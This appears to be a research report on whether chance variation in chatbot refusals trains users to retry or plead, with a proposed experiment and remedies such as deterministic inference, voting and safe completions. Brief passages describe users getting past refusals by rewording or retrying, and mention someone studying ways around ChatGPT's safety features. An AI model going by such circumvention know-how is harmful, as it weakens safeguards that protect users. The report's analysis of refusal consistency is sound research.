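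If a reward arrives during such a burst, it should strengthen the more intense form of the behaviour. Parents sometimes create this pattern by ignoring a child's quiet requests and giving in when the child screams. Ferster and Skinner similarly thought the birds pecked fast partly because food usually came while they were already pecking fast. Accidental reinforcement seems to affect people too. Gore describes an experiment by Bruner and Revusky in which people pressed useless keys in regular patterns, as though the reward depended on it.

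With a chatbot, chance could supply the reward. Suppose users ask plainly twice, then in distress twice if they still have no answer, and then give up. Suppose also that neither the wording nor the earlier refusals affect $p$. A distressed message succeeds if the first two tries fail and at least one of the next two works, which has probability

$$(1-p)^2\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]$$

| $p$ | Success while asking plainly | Success while in distress | Share of successes that follow distress |
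|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 19% | 20% |
| 20% | 36% | 23% | 39% |
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

Reducing $p$ from 50% to 20% makes distress more likely to be rewarded, because more people reach the point of pleading. That chance peaks at 25% when $p$ is about 29%, and then falls. A moderate reduction in $p$ could therefore strengthen pleading, while a large one would weaken it by making success rare. The turning point depends on when people start to plead and how long they keep trying.

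How often bursts happen is less clear. In 1995, Lerman and Iwata reviewed 113 sets of clinical data on extinction and found a burst in 24% of them. Bursts appeared in 36% of cases when extinction was the only treatment and 12% when it was combined with another, such as rewarding a different behaviour. Their definition may partly explain why bursts look uncommon. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* points out that Lerman and Iwata counted a burst only when the behaviour exceeded its highest level before treatment, when it still earned a reward.

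These patients were in treatment for serious behaviour problems, so the percentages can't be applied to chatbot users. The percentages are also based on how often a behaviour occurred, so a user who switched from calm requests to threats without sending more messages would show no burst, even though this report is concerned with that kind of change.

### What to expect if $p$ falls

Suppose a developer reduces $p$ from 20% to 2% for a type of request that users sometimes retry. A user who retries 20 times would average four successes at the old rate and 0.4 at the new one. The chance of at least one success would fall from 99% to 33%. Most new users would therefore have no success to learn from, and the rest would learn slowly. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* describes the same trade-off in general terms, in which partial reinforcement slows learning but makes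 the learned behavior more resistant to extinction.

The minority who do succeed might be harder to discourage. A user who gives up after missing three expected rewards would stop after 15 refusals if they learned at a $p$ of 20%, but after 150 if they learned at 2%. Capaldi's theory also suggests more persistence at the lower rate, since a success there usually follows a longer run of refusals. Nevin's could suggest the opposite, because the lower rate gives the behaviour less momentum. Hardly anyone would make 150 tries, so in practice the prediction is that a few users would keep trying longer than before, while many more would never start.

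None of the human experiments above can confirm this, because they used much higher rates of reward. The lowest rate above zero that Van Fleet reports was 11%, in a button-pushing task by Lewis and Duncan. At 2%, someone playing eight times would have only a 15% chance of winning even once. Pigeons can work at such rates, but experimenters often lower the rate in steps. In *Strain-specific changes in nucleus accumbens transcriptome and motivation for palatable food reward*, mice first received milk for every press, and then each press had a 1/5, 1/10 and finally 1/20 chance of producing milk. Developers who make a chatbot's refusals steadier through a series of small updates could unintentionally train its existing users in the same way.

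If $p$ falls to zero and no change of wording can raise it, new users can't learn from success, and existing users should eventually retry less, though some may try harder first. Angrier messages in the first weeks wouldn't necessarily mean that the change had failed. But if the team reacted by letting some requests through again, the answers would go mainly to the people who were pleading hardest.

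The decline would probably be slower if only some requests had a $p$ of zero. Users can't see $p$, so an occasional success with song lyrics could keep them retrying requests that the assistant will never grant. They would have to learn which kinds of request never succeed, and that is harder if the refusals all look alike.

### Limits of the comparison

Chatbot users get far less practice than laboratory animals. Ferster and Skinner's book covers about 250 million animal responses. Jordan's data suggested that about 4% of retries of a refused prompt succeed. At that rate, a user would need 17 retries for an even chance of one success. The slot-machine players learned from eight plays, but a quarter of those plays paid. Someone who meets a few refusals a month might take years to get as many wins.

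Each attempt also takes a user longer than it takes a pigeon, since a peck takes a fraction of a second and a distressed message may take half a minute to write. When $p$ is 20%, a user needs five messages on average, which take two and a half minutes to write. At 2%, the average is 50 messages, which take 25 minutes. Pressing regenerate is much quicker. If wording has no effect, people who learn from the time a retry takes as well as its result should come to prefer the button, and their retries would contain no emotion.

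People also follow rules they have worked out or been told, and these can override the schedule. In a 1966 experiment, Kaufman, Baron and Kopp paid everyone on the same interval schedule but described it differently to different people. Those who believed pay depended on the number of responses worked much faster than those who believed it came at fixed times. Early researchers were confident that people behave much like animals on these schedules, and *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* reports extinction curves "of appropriate form". But Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, note that people's behaviour in recent laboratory studies has often been insensitive to extinction.

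People could keep believing that pleading works after the evidence for it is gone, or come to believe it without any personal experience. In Lewis and Duncan's slot-machine study, some people only watched the winning plays or heard them described. Overall, they kept playing about as long as people who had played from the start. Chatbot users might start pleading because of a friend's story or a screenshot. A clear explanation that rewording won't change the answer might discourage pleading just as quickly, if users believed it.

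People are also poor judges of their own influence. Gore describes a study by Jenkins and Ward in which people estimated how much control they had over an outcome. Their estimates rose with the number of successes and had no relation to their actual control. In a second study, most people judged sensibly only if they saw a summary of the results without the individual trials, and chatbot users see only individual trials.

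Some researchers doubt that rewards strengthen behaviour. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment with pigeons in which food at one location meant that the next food would be somewhere else. The pigeons moved on instead of repeating the response that had just produced food, and a study with children gave similar results. If a reward works as information about where to find the next one, getting an answer by chance after pleading would teach a user to plead again only if it seemed to be a sign that pleading would work on future requests.

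Finally, chatbot answers differ in value, while a pigeon on a given schedule gets the same grain every time. *The Effects of Amount of Reinforcement and Consummatory Time* (Hay, 1961) reviews experiments in which rats ran faster for larger amounts of food. In one, by Crespi, rats whose reward suddenly shrank ran more slowly than rats that had always had the smaller amount, although three later experiments didn't find this effect. A clinical study, *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated*, found that persistence correlated with how effective the reward had been, but too weakly to guide treatment. The woman who needed lyrics for a funeral would presumably try more often than someone who was just curious, even if both had the same history of refusals.

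Partial replies are especially hard to classify. One verse of the song might act as a small reward or like a near miss on a slot machine, which is a loss that looks almost like a win. The experiments in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* found no effect on persistence, although gambling researchers have long suspected that near misses keep people playing. One of the experiments also cast doubt on extinction as a way to test for the effect. A team that wants to know whether partial replies encourage retries will have to compare how its own users behave after partial replies and after full refusals.

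## Testing whether chatbot users learn to retry

Very little of the evidence on intermittent reward comes from people using chatbots. Some researchers have argued that unpredictable replies make chatbots addictive, and others have recorded how people react when a chatbot refuses a request. None of them measured whether people retry more, or plead more, after a retry has succeeded by chance.

### Are unpredictable replies addictive?

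Shen and Yoon came close to stating the hypothesis in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2025. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, they reviewed earlier research on addiction and inspected the interfaces of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and the companion app Replika. They named four features that could encourage addictive use: unpredictable replies, replies that appear word by word or fade in, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable replies. On unpredictable replies, they argue that people can't know in advance whether a reply will please them, and that uncertain rewards, like those from slot machines, tend to increase dopamine release.

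This is an argument by analogy. Inspecting the interfaces showed that chatbots have these features, and the earlier research describes what similar features do elsewhere, but Iyer mentions no data from chatbot users linking the two. The argument is also about whether a reply pleases the user, which is broader than whether the chatbot refuses.

The same research group later analysed users' own accounts of addictive chatbot use. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 334 Reddit posts and comments, without interviewing anyone. They describe the four features named in 2025 as "theorized", and their findings support two of them. Agreeable replies contributed to addictive use in 13 entries, and instant replies in two. They don't include unpredictable replies or regenerating among the design features they discuss. The main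 attraction they identify is that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which is nearly the opposite of a slot machine's appeal.

That is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers looked for posts about addiction, and someone who often presses regenerate may not think of it as an addiction or mention it. Of the 224 cases they sorted by type, 211 involved roleplay or companionship, where people may behave differently than when they ask an assistant for song lyrics. Two entries describe reactions to restrictions, though neither describes pleading. One user got frustrated with a chatbot's content filter and switched to a chatbot without one, and another spent a lot of time studying ways around ChatGPT's safety features.

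### How people react to refusals

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the best record of everyday behaviour. The researchers collected the full ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, with 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, and used GPT-4o to sort the messages into types. About 7% of the labelled turns were "stated limitations", in which ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, such as look up current events. These are refusals, but most concern what the system can do, so they may not be a good guide to how people react when a chatbot cites a rule.

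Some students reworded their requests and others left. One asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job in a student residence, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer that question in an interview and got a usable outline. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a colouring book. After learning that ChatGPT couldn't see the images, the student insulted it and ended the conversation.

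The closest example of learned retrying comes from a single student's 141-turn session with ChatGPT. Early on, the student insisted on a wrong answer to a statistics question, and ChatGPT changed its answer three times before settling on the student's. About a hundred turns later, the student told ChatGPT it was wrong about a line of code and sent the same line three times, but ChatGPT didn't give in. This repetition is consistent with having learned that insisting works, but it may also have been another test, since the student spent much of the session deliberately testing ChatGPT with faulty code.

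The study's statistics provide little evidence about retrying. Weeks with more replies stating ChatGPT's limitations tended to be followed by weeks with fewer messages, but such replies were also associated with using ChatGPT over a longer period. The second result comes from a model with 23 predictors fitted to 36 students, too few for a reliable estimate. Each message received only one label, so an angry retry could count as a rewording or as frustration, but not both. Ammari and colleagues report no figures on how often students regenerated replies, which would be the most direct evidence of retrying in a log.

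*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 599 people in the United States. Each person saw 18 questions with prewritten answers, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, and some groups saw a short reason with each refusal. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

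Refusals without a reason scored 1.23 when there were two and 1.24 when there were four, so seeing more of them didn't make each one more annoying. Adding a reason raised the score to 1.91 with two refusals, but the rise to 1.41 with four was not statistically significant. Answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals on average, while correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. Getting an answer after a refusal would therefore probably feel rewarding even if the answer was wrong. But participants hadn't chosen the questions and couldn't retry, so the experiment measured how people feel about refusals, not what they do next.

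In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users, which were language models playing roles. They conclude that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user escalates or stops interacting. If people react the same way, making refusals more consistent could backfire. But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to escalate in stages, from mild confusion to blame to challenging the assistant directly, and then to finish in weary detachment. With those instructions, the simulated users' anger peaked around the third and fourth turns. Without them, it hardly changed, even though the chatbots still made at least one mistake in 64 to 97% of conversations, depending on the model. The escalation therefore came mostly from the instructions. This is a reasonable way to test chatbots under pressure, but it isn't evidence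 about how people respond to refusals.

### Why logs alone can't settle the question

A company that runs a chatbot can see far more than 36 histories. It might check whether users who once succeeded by retrying are more likely to retry after their next refusal. They probably are, even if nobody has learned anything, because people who want something badly retry more and so have more chances to succeed.

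Suppose 100 keen users retry after 80% of refusals and 100 casual users retry after 20%, and these habits never change. Each user meets one refusal, and every retry has a 20% chance of success. On average, 16 keen users and 4 casual users will succeed. At the next refusal, 68% of those 20 people will retry, compared with 48% of the other 180. This 20-point difference arises only because the successful group has a larger share of keen users, but it could be mistaken for learning.

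A fairer comparison includes only people who retried. In the example, 80 keen and 20 casual users retried, and chance decided whose retries succeeded. The group that succeeded and the group that failed therefore contain the same share of keen users, and 68% of each will retry next time. In real data, if the group that succeeded retried more often than the group that failed, that would be some evidence of learning.

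This works only if both kinds of user make requests with the same $p$. Suppose instead that $p$ is 10% for keen users' requests and 40% for casual users' requests. The lucky group then contains 8 keen and 8 casual users, and the unlucky group contains 72 keen and 12 casual users. At the next refusal, 50% of the lucky group and 71% of the unlucky group will retry, so success seems to discourage retrying. A company could reduce this problem by estimating $p$ for each refused request with repeated draws and comparing only users whose requests had a similar $p$.

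Other gaps would remain. A user who gives up on the chatbot may have found the answer somewhere else. Unlucky users may stop using the product, leaving only the most persistent of them in the log. The log also doesn't record what users believe. Someone who pleads after every refusal may think pleading works, or may be upset.

### An experiment with fixed and redrawn decisions

An experiment avoids most of these problems because it randomly assigns people to different kinds of refusal. No experiment found so far varies how random the refusals are and then measures how often people retry and how emotional their wording is, though one may exist. A study like the following would fill the gap.

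Participants solve word puzzles for small payments and can ask an assistant for a hint on each. They know that the assistant withholds some hints, but not how it decides. The requests are harmless, and the restriction is invented for the study. Separate software, which ignores what the participant wrote, decides whether to give each hint, and a language model only words the reply. Pleading therefore never helps, and anyone who learns to plead does so because hints happened to follow their pleas.

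In the training phase, everyone works through 20 puzzles in one of three groups:

- In the fixed group, the software decides once for each puzzle. It grants 8 of the 20 requests at the first try and refuses the other 12 however often the participant asks.
- In the redrawn group, the software makes a new decision on every try, with a 40% chance of granting the hint.
- In the matched group, decisions are fixed, but each person is paired with someone who has already finished in the redrawn group and receives the same total number of hints, all of them on first tries.

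The assistant complies with first tries at the same average rate in the fixed and redrawn groups. But if people in the redrawn group retry each refusal once, they will get about five more hints, and that extra help alone might make them persist later. The matched group checks for this, much as Ferster and Skinner's linked boxes did for pigeons. The fixed group is still needed because the matched group gets fewer refusals than the redrawn group. If the redrawn group later retries more than both, neither the extra hints nor the number of refusals is enough to explain the difference.

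Refusals need new wording on every try in all three groups. If the fixed group saw the same text each time, its members might stop because of the repetition, and the experiment would no longer test only the effect of randomness. Participants can retry with a regenerate button or by typing a new message, and they can move on to the next puzzle at any time.

The test phase has 10 new puzzles and is identical for everyone. The assistant grants 4 of the first requests, so that it doesn't seem broken, and refuses 6. After a refusal, every retry fails. This is the extinction phase, and any difference between the groups has to come from their training. The researchers record four things:

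1. Retries. They count how many refused requests each person retries and how often, with the button and typed messages counted separately.
2. Time to giving up. They record both the seconds and the number of tries between the refusal and moving on, because a typed message takes longer than a button press. If the software stops people after 20 tries, the analysis should treat them as not having given up yet.
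3. Emotional intensity. Raters who don't know the participant's group or which try they are reading score each typed message for distress, urgency, guilt and threat.
4. Beliefs. At the end, participants first describe in their own words what changed the assistant's decisions. They then estimate how many of 100 plain retries, and how many of 100 emotional ones, would have worked during training. In the redrawn group, the right answer to both is 40.

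Emotional intensity is the easiest of these to analyse wrongly. If reluctant people learn to retry because refusals vary by chance, they may write calmer messages than people who would have retried anyway. The redrawn group's average message could then become calmer even though more of its members plead. The main measure should therefore be the share of all participants who send at least one clearly emotional message, counting people who never retry as not sending one.

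| Redrawn group in the test phase, compared with both others | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Retries more but doesn't plead more | People learn to retry, not to plead |
| Retries more and pleads more | People learn both, or plead more only because they retry more |
| No clear difference | Twenty puzzles teach too little, or people keep the habits they arrived with |
| Retries less | Consistent refusals lead to more retrying than random ones |

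The retry rate at the first refusal in training provides a baseline, since nobody has yet seen whether a retry works. Suppose 50% of each group retries. If the redrawn group is still at 50% in the test phase and the fixed group has dropped to 30%, random refusals kept people from learning that retrying was useless, but didn't make them more likely to retry than they were at the start. A developer would still have a reason to make refusals steadier, but it would be wrong to say that the refusals had trained users like gamblers.

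Researchers can separate the two explanations for more pleading within the redrawn group. Some of its members will plead during training, and the software will grant 40% of those pleas at random. Researchers can then compare people whose first plea worked with people whose first plea failed. This is like comparing lucky and unlucky retriers in a log, except that here everyone's chance of success is known to be equal. If the lucky ones plead more in the test phase, that would be direct evidence of accidental reinforcement.

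### How many participants it would need

To compare the shares $a$ and $b$ of two groups that do something, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[a(1-a)+b(1-b)]}{(a-b)^2}$$

people. Suppose 30% of the fixed group and 40% of the redrawn group retry the first refusal of the test phase. The formula gives 353 people per group. Pleading is probably rarer and so harder to study. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other send an emotional message, each group needs 683 people.

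The study should be large enough to test for pleading, because emotional escalation is the part of the hypothesis with the least evidence. That requires three groups of 683, or 2,049 people. If researchers expect to exclude 10% for inattention or technical problems, they should recruit about 2,280. Nahar and colleagues paid each participant $2.94 for a session with a median length of about 17 minutes. Paying 2,280 people at that rate would cost about $6,700, before puzzle payments and platform fees. A session with 30 puzzles might well take longer.

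That is many more people than the 470 that Nahar and colleagues calculated for the larger of their two main analyses. They needed fewer people, even to detect a small effect with 95% power, because each participant rated many replies of different kinds, so much of the comparison was within the same person. Their actual groups had about 120 people each. With groups of that size, the retry comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 47%, but would usually miss a rise to 40%.

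People who never retry during training can't learn from a successful retry. If only half the redrawn group retried, a 10-point effect might shrink to 5 points, and the study would need about 1,370 people per group instead of 353. Requiring everyone to retry their first three refusals once would reduce this problem, because 78% of the redrawn group would then see at least one retry succeed. This is better than analysing only people who saw a retry succeed, which would select keen users again, as in the logs. The requirement might itself suggest that retrying is worthwhile, but it would do so equally in every group that met the same number of refusals. A small pilot study can show whether the requirement is necessary.

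The 40% success rate is also ten times the 4% estimated from Jordan's data. If participants show no learning at 40%, they are unlikely to learn at 4% over a similar number of tries. If they do learn, the researchers should repeat the experiment with lower rates and a mixture of requests, most of which never succeed.

A puzzle hint worth a few cents won't make anyone desperate, and some participants may plead as a joke or to see what happens. A lab experiment is therefore better for testing whether people learn to retry than for measuring how upset real users become. A company could test both by randomly giving some users a version that refuses more consistently for several months and measuring how they respond when it refuses harmless requests. People may learn less from two lucky tries in a month than from five in fifteen minutes, and only a study lasting months would show whether they learn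 anything from such infrequent successes.

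## Making refusals less random

Before a company makes its assistant's refusals more consistent, it has to decide which requests the assistant should refuse. A harmless request with a $p$ of 60% produces many flips. The flip rate drops to zero if the assistant always answers the request, which is correct, but it also drops to zero if the assistant always refuses, which is wrong.

A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily more consistent. Of the four models Larsen tested, Gemma refused least often, in 78.5% of its replies, and flipped on the fewest prompts. Qwen 3 refused most often, in 92.5%, and flipped on the most. Four models are too few to establish a pattern. If a team reduces the variation before deciding which prompts a model should refuse, its choice of method will determine which ones the model refuses.

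### Lower temperature

The models Larsen tested flipped on fewer than half as many prompts at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.0. For Llama, a single response at temperature 0 had the prompt's most common label 98.7% of the time. Larsen recommends lower temperatures where safety is critical, but did not test how they affect people who retry. Lowering the temperature requires no extra computation, but it makes stories and suggestions less varied, and some commercial models don't support the setting.

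Lowering the temperature can also make a model consistently choose the less common decision, because temperature acts on individual tokens and the most likely token can lead to the less likely decision. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 30% of the time, "Sorry" 25% and "Sure" 45%, and that the first two always lead to a refusal and the third never does. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses 55% of the time. At 0, it always starts with "Sure" and so always complies.

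### Why temperature 0 still varies

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. If the computer subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, the result is 0.1.

That order depends on the batch of requests the server is processing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers a chip has to add for one request. If the request is alone, the chip splits the work between two processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, each processor has enough to do without splitting, so one of them computes $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. The two results can differ in their last digits. The chip would give the same result every time for the same batch, as Thinking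 Machines Lab stresses, but users can't control how many other people are using the service.

The lab asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the lab replaced the server's arithmetic routines with ones that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were the same.

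Differences this late in a reply will rarely change a refusal, since models tend to refuse in their opening words. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *LLM-42* that replies from Llama 3.1 8B with and without batching usually matched for hundreds of tokens before they diverged. This fits the rate of about 0.16% that Kadadekar found for real changes of decision between batches. Refusals by reasoning models may change more often, because these models can write hundreds of tokens of thinking before the reply begins.

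Replies can also vary because servers save the results they computed for the beginning of a conversation and reuse them when the same text comes in again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with one request at a time, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse, Qwen 2.5 7B behaved differently in 37.4% of test episodes, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits. The episodes were tool-use tasks of about ten requests each, so a single reply would differ less often, and the study didn't measure refusals. But a server is likely to have the input saved when someone regenerates a reply, so the new reply could differ at temperature 0 even with nobody else using the service.

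### What deterministic inference costs

Deterministic inference means running the model so that the same input always gives the same output. The obvious way to do this is to fix the order in which the chip adds numbers, but then it can't use whichever order is fastest.

Deterministic inference slows models down by an amount that varies with the model, the hardware and the workload. It lengthened a test job at Thinking Machines Lab from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, requiring a deterministic reply to just one of them cut the server's total output from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

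Newer methods slow the server down less. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text quickly, then recheck the tokens in a fixed order only for requests that need it. If a token doesn't match, the server rewrites the reply from that point. More than half of the requests needed no rewriting. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines but always give them a batch of the same size, padded with dummy entries if necessary. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with their method. Companies that run their own models can use these methods, but developers who rent a model usually can't change how the provider's servers do arithmetic.

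An assistant can be deterministic at temperatures above 0. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a fixed seed controls the chance in sampling, and deterministic arithmetic controls the numerical variation. With both, LMSYS gets the same reply to the same input and seed at any temperature. A company could calculate the seed from the text of each request, so that regenerating never changed the reply but different requests still got varied replies.

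### Deciding once

A simpler method is to store the decision. The first time a request is made, the system records whether the assistant refused. If the same request is made again with the same conversation before it, the system gives the model the earlier decision to follow, and the model writes a new reply. This takes very few resources and needs no special arithmetic.

Storing a decision doesn't make it more likely to be right. If 1,000 different requests each have a $p$ of 20%, about 200 of them will get a permanent yes and 800 a permanent no. The average compliance rate and the number of wrong decisions stay the same. If all users share the stored decisions, one unlucky draw affects everyone who sends that request. A team should therefore review common requests before it stores any decisions.

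Stored decisions and seeds calculated from the text share a weakness: they fix the outcome for only one exact wording, so a user who changes a few words gets a new draw. This matters a great deal for emotional escalation, because these remedies stop users from retrying by pressing regenerate, which involves no emotion, while a desperate message can still work. If $p$ is 20%, a refused user could originally do either and succeed one time in five. With the remedy in place, regenerating never works, but the desperate message still works one time in five. A calm rewording would work as often, but many users won't try one.

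Looser matching helps a little. The system can safely ignore capitalization and extra spaces, but if it treats all requests with similar meanings as the same, it will sometimes miss a detail that should have changed the decision.

### A threshold on the refusal probability

The system can estimate how likely the model is to refuse and apply a fixed rule, instead of drawing a decision at random. It can make the estimate by comparing first-token scores, as Miao and colleagues did, or with classifiers trained on the model's internal states, as Ri and colleagues did. A request with a $p$ of 20% has an 80% chance of refusal. If the rule is to refuse whenever the estimate is above 50%, the system refuses that request every time, in any wording that leaves $p$ at 20%. If the rule is to refuse only above 90%, the system always answers it. Someone has to choose the threshold, which at least makes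 the policy explicit.

The estimate takes little computing but requires access to the model's internals. It can also be wrong, because some replies open with an apology and then comply. Refusals then vary by chance only when a request is so close to the threshold that a rounding difference puts it on the other side.

Wording is a bigger problem near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%. If a plea raises $p$ from 20% to 40%, the assistant refuses both the plain and the emotional version, so pleading gains nothing. But if a plea raises $p$ from 40% to 60%, the assistant always refuses the plain version and always grants the emotional one, which turns an advantage of 20 percentage points into one of 100. A team that uses a threshold should first check how far emotional wording shifts the estimate.

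### Voting over several draws

If a team can't see the model's scores, it can draw several replies, label each one and follow the majority. With five draws, the assistant complies if at least three of them do, which has probability

$$P_{\text{vote}} = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

When $p$ is 0.2, the three terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, which add up to 0.058. If each retry triggers a new vote, the chance of success within three tries falls from 49% to $1-0.942^3$, or 16%.

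| $p$ for one draw | Compliance with a five-draw vote | Success within 3 tries, no vote | Success within 3 tries, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 27% | 3% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 49% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% | 78% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Voting makes the model's more frequent decision on each request even more likely. It works well when $p$ is near 0 or 1 and does nothing at 50%. In the earlier mixed example, in which 13% of requests had a $p$ of 50% and the rest a $p$ of 0, a five-draw vote would leave every retry as likely to succeed as before. When $p$ is near 50%, adding more draws helps only slowly. At 40%, even 15 draws leave a 21% chance of compliance.

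Voting also changes average compliance, lowering it for requests the assistant answers less than half the time and raising it for those it answers more than half the time. Requiring all five draws to comply changes it more. The assistant would then answer only 77% of the time a harmless request that it used to answer 95% of the time.

For high-stakes decisions, Larsen recommends sampling several responses and taking the majority decision. For Llama at temperature 1.0, the majority of three responses matched the majority of all five 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single response. The three responses were among the five, so agreement was somewhat higher than it would be with new responses. The majority can also match the model's usual decision when that decision is wrong.

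Five draws take about five times as much computing as one. The system can reduce this by stopping as soon as three agree, which takes 3.6 draws on average when $p$ is 20%. The system also needs a labeller, whose mistakes affect the vote.

The remedies can be combined, and the table compares them for a request with a $p$ of 20%. It assumes that rewording doesn't change $p$ and that, under remedies that leave some randomness, each new wording gets an independent draw.

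| Remedy | Success within 3 tries, same wording | Success within 3 tries, new wording each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| One draw, then stored | 20% | 49% |
| A five-draw vote on every try | 16% | 16% |
| A five-draw vote, then stored | 6% | 16% |
| An accurate estimate with a 50% threshold | 0% | 0% |

### Training for the same decision in different words

None of these methods helps if rewording changes $p$. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same information about setting off fireworks remotely, one worded like a technical exercise and the other more openly suspicious. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. The researchers attribute the difference to training that teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent.

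A developer could instead train the model on several wordings of each request and reward it for making the same correct decision on all of them. Larsen suggests that safety training could penalize inconsistent refusals, but doesn't test the idea. The reward has to depend on the decision being correct, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent. The training also needs pairs of requests in which one adds a relevant fact, or the model may learn to ignore explanations. Even then, users will find wordings unlike any in the training data.

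### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to choose among a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives general information without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display and may be planning either a celebration or a bomb.

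In the last stage of training, one model scores each reply for safety, $s$, and another for helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A fully helpful but clearly unsafe reply earns $1 \times 0 = 0$. A safe but bare refusal might earn $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and a safe partial answer $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The helpfulness score counts good alternatives and clear reasons for refusing, so the model can still earn a reward when it has to decline.

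Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new training gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear and was about as safe as the other model otherwise. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old model's in 30%.

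A partial answer reduces what a user can gain by retrying. If a full answer is worth 1 to the user and the chance $p$ of getting one is 20%, a retry after a bare refusal is worth 0.2 on average. After a partial answer worth 0.6, a full answer would add only 0.4, so a retry is worth 0.08. The woman with the funeral might stop retrying if the assistant summarized the song and told her where to find licensed lyrics. But a partial answer might also encourage her to try for the rest, and the amount of detail can vary by chance, as refusals do.

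It is unclear whether the training reduces flips. Yuan and colleagues drew four replies to every prompt, enough to count disagreements, but their main results are averages. Jordan's later measurements included GPT-5 mini, from the model family in which OpenAI introduced safe completions. About 9% of the prompts it refused were movable, so if it had this training, chance still affected some of its refusals.

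### Keeping the refusal in view

The regenerate button normally deletes the refusal from the model's input before the model tries again. A company could leave the refusal in, perhaps with an instruction to change the decision only if it was mistaken. This would take little effort, and the system could still delete ordinary answers when a user just wants a different version.

The effect is hard to predict, since an earlier refusal raised compliance for some models in Jordan's experiment and lowered it for others. A team can measure it with the test described above, which repeats a request with and without the refusal in the conversation. Users could avoid the effect by opening a new conversation.

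### The case against fixed decisions

Some refusals are mistakes, and when an assistant's decisions vary by chance, users can get past those mistakes by retrying. If the assistant grants a harmless request 40% of the time, 78% of users will have an answer within three tries. If it instead refuses every request it would grant less than half the time, none of them will. The estimate that about 4% of retries succeed leaves out clearly harmful requests, so many of those successes correct mistaken refusals. Eliminating them by always refusing makes the assistant worse.

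Most people can't get a human to review a chatbot's refusal, so retrying may be their only way to contest it. It is a poor way, because it depends on luck and patience and works equally well for people who shouldn't get an answer. But removing it without a replacement mainly hurts people with reasonable requests, because anyone determined to misuse the assistant can reword the request many times, open new conversations or switch to a less careful product.

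*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic inference in general, arguing that it suppresses variability essential to how language models work. Gond and colleagues agree that creative tasks benefit from chance. This is a good reason to make only the decision to refuse deterministic and let the wording vary.

Fixed outputs can also hide a weakness from testers. If a request has a $p$ of 2% and its stored draw is a refusal, the model will pass every repeat of the same test, but users who word the request slightly differently will sometimes get an answer. Nguyen and colleagues sampled at an ordinary temperature because deterministic output suppresses the variation they wanted to measure.

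### Letting facts change the decision

The best reply to these objections is to give users a better way to appeal. When the assistant refuses, it can say what kind of rule applies and which facts would matter, and give the user a place to add them. For the song, these facts might be that it is old enough to be out of copyright or that the user wrote it. The system then decides again based on the request and the added facts, using the same threshold or vote. If the user adds nothing relevant, the decision stays the same, whether the message is calm or desperate.

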